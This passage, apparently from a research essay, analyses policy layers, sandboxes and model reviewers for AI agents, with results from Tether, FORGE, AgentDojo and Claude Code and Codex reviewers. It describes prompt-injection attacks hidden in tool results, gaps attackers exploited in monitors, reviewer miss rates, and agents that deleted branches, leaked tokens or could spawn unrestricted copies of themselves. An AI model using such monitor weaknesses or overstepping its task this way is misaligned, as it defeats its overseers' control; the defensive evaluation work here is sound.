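3. Tether translates the record into one or more of 11 abstract actions: *read*, *write*, *create*, *delete*, *copy*, *concatenate*, *sendNet*, *recvNet*, *uploadNet*, *downloadNet* and *escalatePrivilege*.
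4. A monitor checks the actions against the policy. It keeps a label for every file, from *Public* to *Secret*, and another for the agent's context.
5. If the policy allows everything, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

When the agent copies the inventory, the copy inherits the label *Sensitive*. One rule against uploading sensitive files therefore works after any number of copies, whichever program made them. The rule also covers `curl` reading and sending a file in one call, since Tether reports that command as an *uploadNet* with a named file.

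Naccio's platform interface did a similar job. Tether's version is easier to maintain because Linux has only a few hundred system calls, which every program has to go through, while Java has thousands of methods. But if the translation has a gap, the same event is still missed in every policy. Sistla and colleagues had a model attack Tether on ten tasks. Early on, the attacks succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the attacks no longer succeeded.

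Their policy has 24 rules, plus lists of protected paths and permitted hosts. They used the same rules for two benchmarks of software and system-administration work, which together have more than 400 main tasks. For each task, they also used the task's description to set labels and lists of permitted hosts and paths. If a task required writing to a protected folder, for example, they allowed it for that task. Somebody would have to repeat this step for every new task.

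They then replayed recorded runs of agents, some harmless and some with a hidden attack:

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent edited a protected file such as `/etc/passwd`, often because it was installing a package. In seven, it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct, since nobody had asked for the edit or declared the host. A user whose installation failed would probably disagree, and the researchers suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. The other 17 came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file it can reach. Tether then treats the agent as having read secret files, even if nothing from them appeared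 in the results, and blocks what follows.

Even a rate of 5% can be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for every real attack. The rates may also make the policy look better than it is, since Sistla and colleagues refined it on traces from the benchmarks.

The results cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. It can't track background processes or what a query does inside a database. A stricter policy can block both or ask the user, but it also stops an agent whose job is to fix a database. Of the replayable runs left out of the results, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena were ones that no monitor of this kind could handle, because someone would have to judge the content. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in a file it is supposed to edit makes exactly the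 system calls that the policy allows.

### Rules for agents without a shell

An agent with a fixed set of tools can still need a long policy. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. Each business had hundreds of lines of written rules, which the researchers translated into several dozen Datalog rules. These describe the business, not the many ways to perform one action. For instance, an agent may cancel a ticket if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, flies in business class, has insurance that covers the reason, or was on a flight that the airline cancelled.

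The policies did not lower task completion. Agents completed 81.5% of the airline tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it, and 87.4% of the shop tasks with it and 86.3% without it. FORGE blocked at least one call in 199 runs, and the agent still finished the task in 160 of them. A conventional program often fails when a monitor refuses a request, as Elasticsearch's backups to Google Cloud did. An agent receives the reason for the refusal and can look up the missing information or ask the customer to confirm.

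Results were worse on open-ended tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the results of tool calls. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on it, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In all three rows of the table, the host also repeated the user's request after each batch of results, which by itself makes attacks less likely to succeed.

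| Policy | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block consequential actions once the context contains untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check where each action's arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The blunt policy in the second row resembles "no message sent after a file is read", and it prevented more than half of the agent's harmless work. The finer policy recovered much of that work but required many more decisions from its authors. They had to sort every tool that changes something into a class, such as deletion or cancellation, and define what counts as a request for each. When a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy uses the file listing to identify it. Agents sometimes listed the files again after the deletion, so the next file became the largest and the policy let them delete it too. Palumbo and colleagues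 added another rule in response.

Even so, FORGE refused at least one action in 151 of 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed only 36 of those. The policy also had no rule comparing a booking with the user's price limit. In one task, a user asked for a hotel in Paris below a certain price, and an attacker's instruction told the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. Because the rule was missing, FORGE allowed the booking in three runs without the repeated request.

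### Policies drafted by language models

The builders of SASI and Naccio didn't have language models that could write policies. Such models might matter a great deal for agents, whose tasks vary so much that one policy rarely fits them all. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for setting new permissions for each task. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could redo them for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

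The drafts are often wrong, however. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each policy in one attempt. The model made mistakes in 62.5% of the policies that were meant to forbid something. It left out the ownership condition in 60% of cases where a right belonged only to a record's owner, and the status condition in 44% of cases where a right depended on the record's status. A rule about "the assigned nurse" can turn into a rule about any nurse. Such mistakes permit too much, and a syntax check doesn't catch them. These figures are for the baseline that the paper's more careful method was designed to beat, so better procedures should produce fewer errors.

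Palumbo and colleagues used one such procedure and mostly got the opposite error. They had a model translate the airline's written rules into Datalog five times. Software checked that every written requirement had a matching Datalog rule and every Datalog rule a matching requirement. A model then described each Datalog rule in plain language without seeing the original text, so that the pipeline could compare the description with the original. Finally, a model judged recorded decisions, and the pipeline revised the policy until it agreed with the model.

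Each of the five translations went through 15 test runs on tasks it had not been built from. Two had no failures, matching the human-written policy, while the worst failed in a third of its runs. Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations on a single task. In these cases, the translated policy either required an accepted reason for every cancellation, though the airline requires one only when the customer relies on insurance, or required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation.

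The checks missed this because the recorded runs contained only three attempted cancellations, and all three broke the rules. A policy that forbade every cancellation would have agreed with the judge each time. Tools that infer a policy from observed runs have the same weakness. The experiment was also better at finding wrongful denials than excessive permissions, because it scored task completion, and an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule.

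The judge was also not independent, because it used the same model as the translator and the two could agree on the same misreading of a requirement. *MetaPermit* (2026) adds that a model may produce different policies for tasks with nearly the same meaning, which makes it harder for a person to review one policy and trust the next.

Mathematical proof gives a stronger check against policies that permit too much, provided that somebody has stated the right property to prove. Sistla and colleagues also had a model draft and revise their rules, then used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to establish seven properties of the result, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. These proofs can't show whether a policy permits too little, because a policy that forbids everything would have all seven properties. To find wrongful denials, the researchers still had to try the policy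 on harmless runs.

Application developers could take over some of the remaining work. Under *AC4A* (2026), an application describes its data as a hierarchy and computes which permissions an action needs. The user then decides which to grant. This helps only if the applications an agent uses supply such a description.

Policy effort is therefore an obstacle again. An agent with a few narrow tools can have a short and complete policy, but short policies such as *LimitWrite* already existed in 1999. For agents with a shell or open-ended tasks, somebody has to specify what each task may access. If a model drafts the policy, someone who knows what the task should be allowed to access has to check it. The translation from many concrete operations to a few abstract ones has improved, and Tether shares it across all programs and tasks.

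### How often tools change

A policy that names tools can become outdated when the tools' maintainers change them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and withdrawn another 22.1%. The modifications include new descriptions, which do not affect a rule based on a tool's name or arguments, so between 22.1% and 54.6% of the original tools were withdrawn or changed in ways that could make such a rule outdated.

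Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, so the figure overstates the problem for a policy layer. More seriously, 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell a routine move from a takeover by looking at the registry. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it doesn't show when a tool changed.

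### What a stale rule does

Suppose the policy names `read_file` and `send_email`, and the server's developer then changes the tools. The result depends on whether the policy allows or forbids tools that it doesn't mention:

| Change | Policy allows unlisted tools | Policy forbids unlisted tools |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` becomes `read_document` | Missed event, since the state never changes | Wrongful denial |
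| The server adds `post_message` | Missed event | Wrongful denial, if the task needs it |
| `read_file` gains an argument that sends the contents to a web address | Missed event | Missed event |
| `send_email` disappears | The rule matches nothing | The rule matches nothing |

Forbidding unlisted tools helps when a tool's name changes, but not when a listed tool gains a new capability. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test in which a server changed `read_file` in the middle of a session, adding an argument called `webhookUrl` and dropping a restriction on which files the tool could read, but keeping the same name and description. None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked the user to approve the tool again. VS Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name. The test covered user approvals rather than written policies, but a policy rule that checks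 only the name would fail in the same way.

MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the protocol does not require the host to ask for consent again.

Agents also make such failures harder to notice. If a developer renames a method, a conventional program that calls it stops working, and somebody investigates. An agent receives the new list of tools and usually carries on, calling `read_document` while the policy still checks for `read_file`. Liu and colleagues found that changes to tools lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only about 14%.

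A host could store each tool's definition and ask for approval whenever it changes. In the data behind *SchemaCaps*, this would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, 807 of them only for a new title or description. Comparing only the arguments would still have required 1,197 approvals. People who face that many requests will probably stop reading them.

Comparing definitions also can't reveal changes in a tool's behavior. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a server for databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 ran a call that altered the database, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The definition didn't show this difference. GitHub's server changed a default, so if a call to `create_repository` doesn't specify whether the new repository should be private, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. A policy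 author who had checked version 1.4 might reasonably allow the call, and going back to version 1.3 would then publish the user's code.

It is less clear how common such hidden changes are. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to 16 servers over 77 days and found seven tools whose results changed although the servers' recorded versions did not. At least one tool in the test reports current conditions, so some changes in results are to be expected.

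Tether avoids much of this for commands on the user's own machine, because a renamed program still has to use system calls to read a file. It can't do this for a tool on somebody else's server, because the local machine only sends a request and the effects happen on the server, where Tether can't observe them.

Agent policy layers therefore have part of the same breakage problem. FORGE's wrappers depend on a few functions in each agent framework, so they need far less maintenance than a rewriter, which has to keep up with compilers and file formats. But the rules still go out of date. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their Copilot policy for Copilot's tools, and anyone who wants to use it with another agent first has to find all of that agent's tools that can edit or publish code.

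## Sandboxes, model reviewers and policy ownership for agents

People who run agents can restrict them without writing rules about tools. An operating-system sandbox can limit what the agent's commands reach, a second language model can review its actions, the user can approve them one by one, and the services the agent calls can enforce their own permissions. If these safeguards stop most of the harm people worry about, few will bother to write a policy.

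### What each safeguard can stop

Suppose that an agent maintains a web shop from the folder `/home/ann/shop` and also answers the shop's customers. It could do several kinds of damage:

- It deletes `/home/ann/photos`, which is outside the project.
- It reads a secret payment key from a settings file, copies it into a test file and, an hour later, pushes the test file to a public code repository.
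- It refunds a customer $650, although company rules limit refunds to $500.

A sandbox prevents the deletion if it makes everything outside the project read-only. It prevents the leak only if it cuts off the network or blocks the site that hosts the repository, but many developers need that access. It can't prevent the refund without also blocking permitted refunds, because both go to the same server.

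A model reviewer can take more into account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it can connect copying the settings file with the later push. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous, and the results of tool calls because an attacker could hide instructions in them. Without those results, the reviewer can't recognise a key that the agent found in a file with a harmless name. It would block the refund only if somebody had given it the $500 limit.

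A user who reads the approval prompt won't let the agent delete the photos. The leak is harder to spot, because each prompt shows one step and the last prompt may show only `git push`. Approval won't stop the refund if the user is the employee who wants to make it.

Permissions that a service enforces apply regardless of what the agent or its user does. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, for example, the database company's access rules apply to every query from its coding agent, even in the mode where a model reviews actions. A payment service could refuse any refund above $500, if it offers such a setting, but it has no control over Ann's photos.

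| Safeguard | Deletion outside the project | Leak over several steps | Forbidden refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or container | Yes | Only by restricting the network | No |
| Model reviewer | Usually | Often, if the tool calls show that the data is secret | Only if it has the rule |
| User approval | If the user reads the prompt | Unlikely | Not if the user wants the refund |
| Service permissions | No | Only if the service controls the data or the destination | Yes, if the service supports the rule |
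| Written policy on tool calls | Yes, if it covers shell commands | Yes, if it tracks copies, as Tether does | Yes |

A written policy is therefore most useful for company rules that the service doesn't enforce.

### What the products switch on by default

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to review the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans have used this mode since August 2026, unless the user had chosen another setting. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, while shell commands and most other actions go to the reviewer. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In October, Anthropic still described the new default as upcoming for large companies.

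Claude Code also has an operating-system sandbox, which users set up with the command `/sandbox`. Anthropic warns that the sandbox doesn't cover everything that runs in a session. For instance, it restricts shell commands but not the agent's other built-in tools.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox instead. By default, Codex can change files only in the current project and in temporary folders, and its commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It asks the user before exceeding these limits. A model called Auto-review can answer these requests for the user, but only if the user enables it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide. Enabling it doesn't expand what the sandbox allows.

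OpenAI could choose one sandbox boundary for all users because nearly all coding work happens inside a project folder. Developers who sandboxed their own programs with Seccomp had no such common boundary.

Amazon sells a policy layer for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools that checks each request against policies written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. In one AWS example, a policy lets an agent process refunds only below $500. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

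This policy would stop the $650 refund, but not two refunds of $325. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so a limit on the total works only if other software tracks the running total and supplies it. The policy also has no effect until the customer attaches it to a gateway and chooses enforcement over AWS's log-only mode.

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines a sandbox with written policies. It uses Landlock and Seccomp to restrict files and system calls, and sends all network traffic through a proxy. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the defaults. The proxy blocks every destination that isn't in the policy and prompts an operator to decide whether to add it. For destinations in the policy, the operator can also write rules about individual web requests, such as allowing reads but not deletions. By default, the proxy logs requests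 that violate these rules but still forwards them.

OpenShell's built-in policy also shows how much depends on who writes the policy. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, it fully covers Claude Code and partly covers OpenCode, another coding agent. It doesn't cover Codex, so anyone who wants to run Codex in OpenShell must first supply a complete policy.

| Product | Active by default | Left to the customer |
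|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual and team plans | Model reviewer | Sandbox, extra rules |
| Codex | Sandbox without network access, user approval | Model reviewer, network rules |
| AgentCore | No policy until the customer attaches one | Cedar rules, choice between logging and enforcing |
| OpenShell | Sandbox, blocked network, operator approval | Blocking of forbidden web requests, policies for most agents |

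Model reviewers have not replaced policies altogether. Anthropic's reviewer works from more than twenty blocking rules in plain language, such as one against sending internal data to outside services. Customers can edit these rules or add their own, but they can start without writing any.

### How often users approve

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a rate that had risen to 97% by August 2026. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

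In an experiment that gives better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

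The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people are probably more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the result agrees with what Felt and colleagues found about Android users and permission lists.

Users who tire of prompts write rules to avoid them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any Python or Node.js program, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

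Claude Code's users wrote policies, but mostly to get rid of the permission prompts. Java developers did much the same when they granted `AllPermission` to everything. Auto mode now ignores the broadest Claude Code rules, because they would let dangerous commands skip the model reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one configuration file had a rule that always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

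They also describe what typically happens to 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handles 9,280 without any review. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and stops and asks the user after the other 3. The 99% approval rate is auto-review's, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one for users.

### How often model reviewers are wrong

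Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the excessive ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent might then overwrite the project's history on the server, and the reviewer would treat the request as permission. A written rule against overwriting history would block this whatever the user had said.

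Anthropic has since improved the reviewer. The safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, and the share that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 hidden instructions ten times each on several models. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so the test is weak evidence about the reviewer. It is better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review.

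Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. But testers found ways to mislead it, so Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. It does not review what happens inside the sandbox.

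A reviewer with these error rates is a clear improvement for a user who would otherwise click through every prompt, but a company that wants to prevent any refund above $500 needs something more reliable.

### Checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a case where policies made software more useful, although people have usually regarded them as a burden that makes it less useful. In the paper's benchmark, an agent handles 50 customer-service tasks for an airline. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formed request, even if it breaks the airline's rules. When the agent cancels a booking that it shouldn't, the tool reports success, but the task counts as failed because the final database is wrong. In tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, 78% of failures were of this silent kind.

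They added four short Python checks that examine the proposed call and the database before anything changes. One blocks cancellations that the airline's rules forbid. The others check baggage charges, prevent changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. As with FORGE, the agent receives the reason for a refusal.

| Test | Runs with and without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
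|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o-mini | 250 each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Same, repeated with new random seeds | 750 each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 250 each | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail shop | 64 each | 62.5% | 57.8% |

Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini, so the gain there is unlikely to be luck. The result for GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model, is less certain because they did not repeat it and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

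They attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls in their audit, all correctly. Their other figures support this only weakly. Success fell by just 2 points when they removed that check from a set of five, and rose by 3 to 6 points when they removed any one of the others. The baggage check was clearly harmful, since it blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. So even a set of four or five rules can contain a bad one, and the authors found this one only by comparing each refusal with the correct solution.

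The checks didn't help in the retail shop, because its tools already refuse forbidden requests. One check there had a bug that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out such redundant checks or building the rule into the tool. The airline could also have built its cancellation rule into its tools. The study is therefore good evidence for checking an agent's actions, but weaker evidence for using a separate policy layer to do it.

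The authors also wrote the checks and tested them on the same 50 tasks. They didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the model's instructions, though that would probably not have helped in one task, where the customer lies to get a cancellation. The versions with checks solved this task in all 16 runs, and those without solved it at most once in 16. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never finished.

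### Is demand stronger than it was for inlined monitors?

Users have more reason to want restrictions on agents than on ordinary programs, because an agent, unlike a mail program, can decide on its own to delete things. Anthropic's internal incident log includes two cases in which no attacker was involved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches on a server. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster.

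Large companies also sell policy layers for agents, whereas none sold SASI, Naccio or Polymer. AWS charges for each policy evaluation, and in June 2026 it added checks for harmful content and sensitive information to the same layer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). In October, NVIDIA (2026) published a reference architecture for running OpenShell at scale. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Red Hat have described templates for their own products. These offerings show that vendors expect demand, but neither AWS nor NVIDIA seems to have published how many customers enforce a policy they wrote themselves.

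There is also evidence that people drop written rules once they have an alternative. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and Anthropic reports that the company's software development no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person for review, then abandoned it when auto mode came out. Anthropic picked these customers to advertise auto mode, so they are not a fair sample, but they did give up methods that worked.

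The effort may put off others. LeMagIT writes that OpenShell currently looks expensive and laborious to manage. Anthropic similarly complains that somebody has to reconfigure a sandbox for each new capability.

Competition is therefore a serious obstacle to written policies for coding agents, more so than it was for inlined monitors. Java's Security Manager had few users, whereas Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's reviewer are already running when a user starts work, and they stop much of what an ordinary user fears. Competition is a minor obstacle for company rules about refunds, bookings or customer records, because a sandbox can't apply such rules and a reviewer applies them unreliably. The only strong rival there is a service that enforces the rule itself.

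### An assistant with tools from three suppliers

Company rules need an owner, and a company's assistant often combines software from many sources. Suppose that a furniture retailer gives its customer-service staff an assistant with a customer database, a payment service and an e-mail service, each from a different supplier. Five kinds of party could set rules for it:

| Party | What it knows | What it may decide |
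|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model tends to fail, but nothing about the retailer | What the model refuses to do for anyone |
| Maker of the agent software | How requests reach the tools | Default rules, and whose settings take precedence |
| Author of each tool | What that tool does, but not what happens to its data elsewhere | Which requests the service accepts |
| Employer | Refund limits, confidential data, staff duties | Which tools staff may use, and how |
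| User | What this customer needs | What to request, within the employer's limits |

A clerk asks the assistant to refund a customer $650 for a broken table and to e-mail her the history of her complaint. The payment service would accept any refund up to the table's price, but the retailer limits refunds to $500. The gateway refuses the refund because a prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar. This is the right outcome, since the refund would come from the retailer's money.

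Other products also apply the stricter party's rules. In Codex, an administrator's requirements override a user's settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses this to prevent its own staff from choosing a mode without a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user's permissions for an app can't override the workspace's policy or widen the user's access in the app itself.

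An action then goes ahead only if every party allows it. As with Java's Security Manager, this makes wrongful denials more likely. If the assistant refuses a legitimate refund, the cause could be the model, the reviewer, the payment service or the retailer's own policy, and the clerk has to find out whom to ask.

A rule for the complaint history is harder to write, because no supplier knows enough to write it. Suppose some of the notes are labelled "internal". The database supplier knows about the label but can't see where the assistant sends the text, and the e-mail supplier can see the recipient but not where the text came from. Only the agent software has both facts, and only the retailer can say whether customers may read internal notes. To write the rule, the retailer has to learn what the database supplier means by "internal" and find out if that ever changes.

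Refusing an action whenever somebody objects doesn't settle every conflict. Say the retailer requires a confirmation e-mail after each refund, and the clerk has told the assistant always to ask before sending e-mail. The clerk approves a $300 refund and goes to lunch. The refund goes through, but the confirmation waits for the clerk's approval. To avoid this, the policy would have to allow the refund only when the e-mail can also be sent.

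The retailer also depends on how suppliers describe their tools. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool that its author has labelled destructive. If the payment supplier forgot that label, Codex might not ask.

### Keeping each party's rules identifiable

When several parties' rules reach the model as text, they can get lost or mixed up with ordinary documents. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies how this happens. When a long task produces more text than fits into the model's context, the agent software shortens or drops older messages. A rule in those messages may disappear, or it may be weakened, so that "delete files only if the test succeeds" becomes "delete files when appropriate". It may also stay intact but apply to the wrong thing, if "this repository" now refers to a different one.

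Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and varied how much text had to fit in the available space. Rules in a protected part of the context always survived, but those stored as ordinary messages were often lost. With one of OpenHands's methods for shortening the history, these ordinary-message rules survived in every case when the text took up three-quarters of the space and in none once it filled the space.

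The danger may be smaller than this suggests. The original recordings never used more than about 11% of the space, so the overflow was artificial. In a separate test with 90 runs, the rule was missing or damaged in 20, but the models never proposed an unsafe action. The tool descriptions still contained hints about what was allowed, which may have helped.

The proposed remedy is to keep rules in a register outside the conversation. Each entry records who issued the rule, who and what it covers, its conditions and its priority. A rule gets its authority from this record, not its wording, so a customer's e-mail labelled "system policy" doesn't become a rule. Before each model call, the software checks that all the relevant rules fit into the context, and stops if they don't. In an overload test, software without this check continued with incomplete rules in 25 of 48 cases, and adding the check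 made it stop in all 25. A separate monitor then compares the model's proposed action with the registered rules.

With such a register, the furniture retailer's clerk would know whom to ask, because every refusal could include the name of the party that issued the rule. Somebody would still have to decide which party has priority when two disagree. The experiments test whether rules survive and don't cover how to settle such disputes.

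Unclear ownership is a smaller obstacle for companies' agents than it was for inlined monitors. A company can put a gateway between its agent and the suppliers' tools without changing anyone's code, so it doesn't need the suppliers' permission. It also has a reason to pay for the gateway, since it loses money when its agent issues a forbidden refund. However, it still doesn't know how the suppliers' tools behave.

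Individual users are worse off. They have the authority to restrict their own agents, but the figures on approvals and broad rules suggest that most won't use it well, so the makers of the agent software write the rules for them. The makers don't take full responsibility for the result. Anthropic recommends that users personally review important changes to running systems, and Snowflake tells customers not to rely on its reviewer as their only control in sensitive environments.
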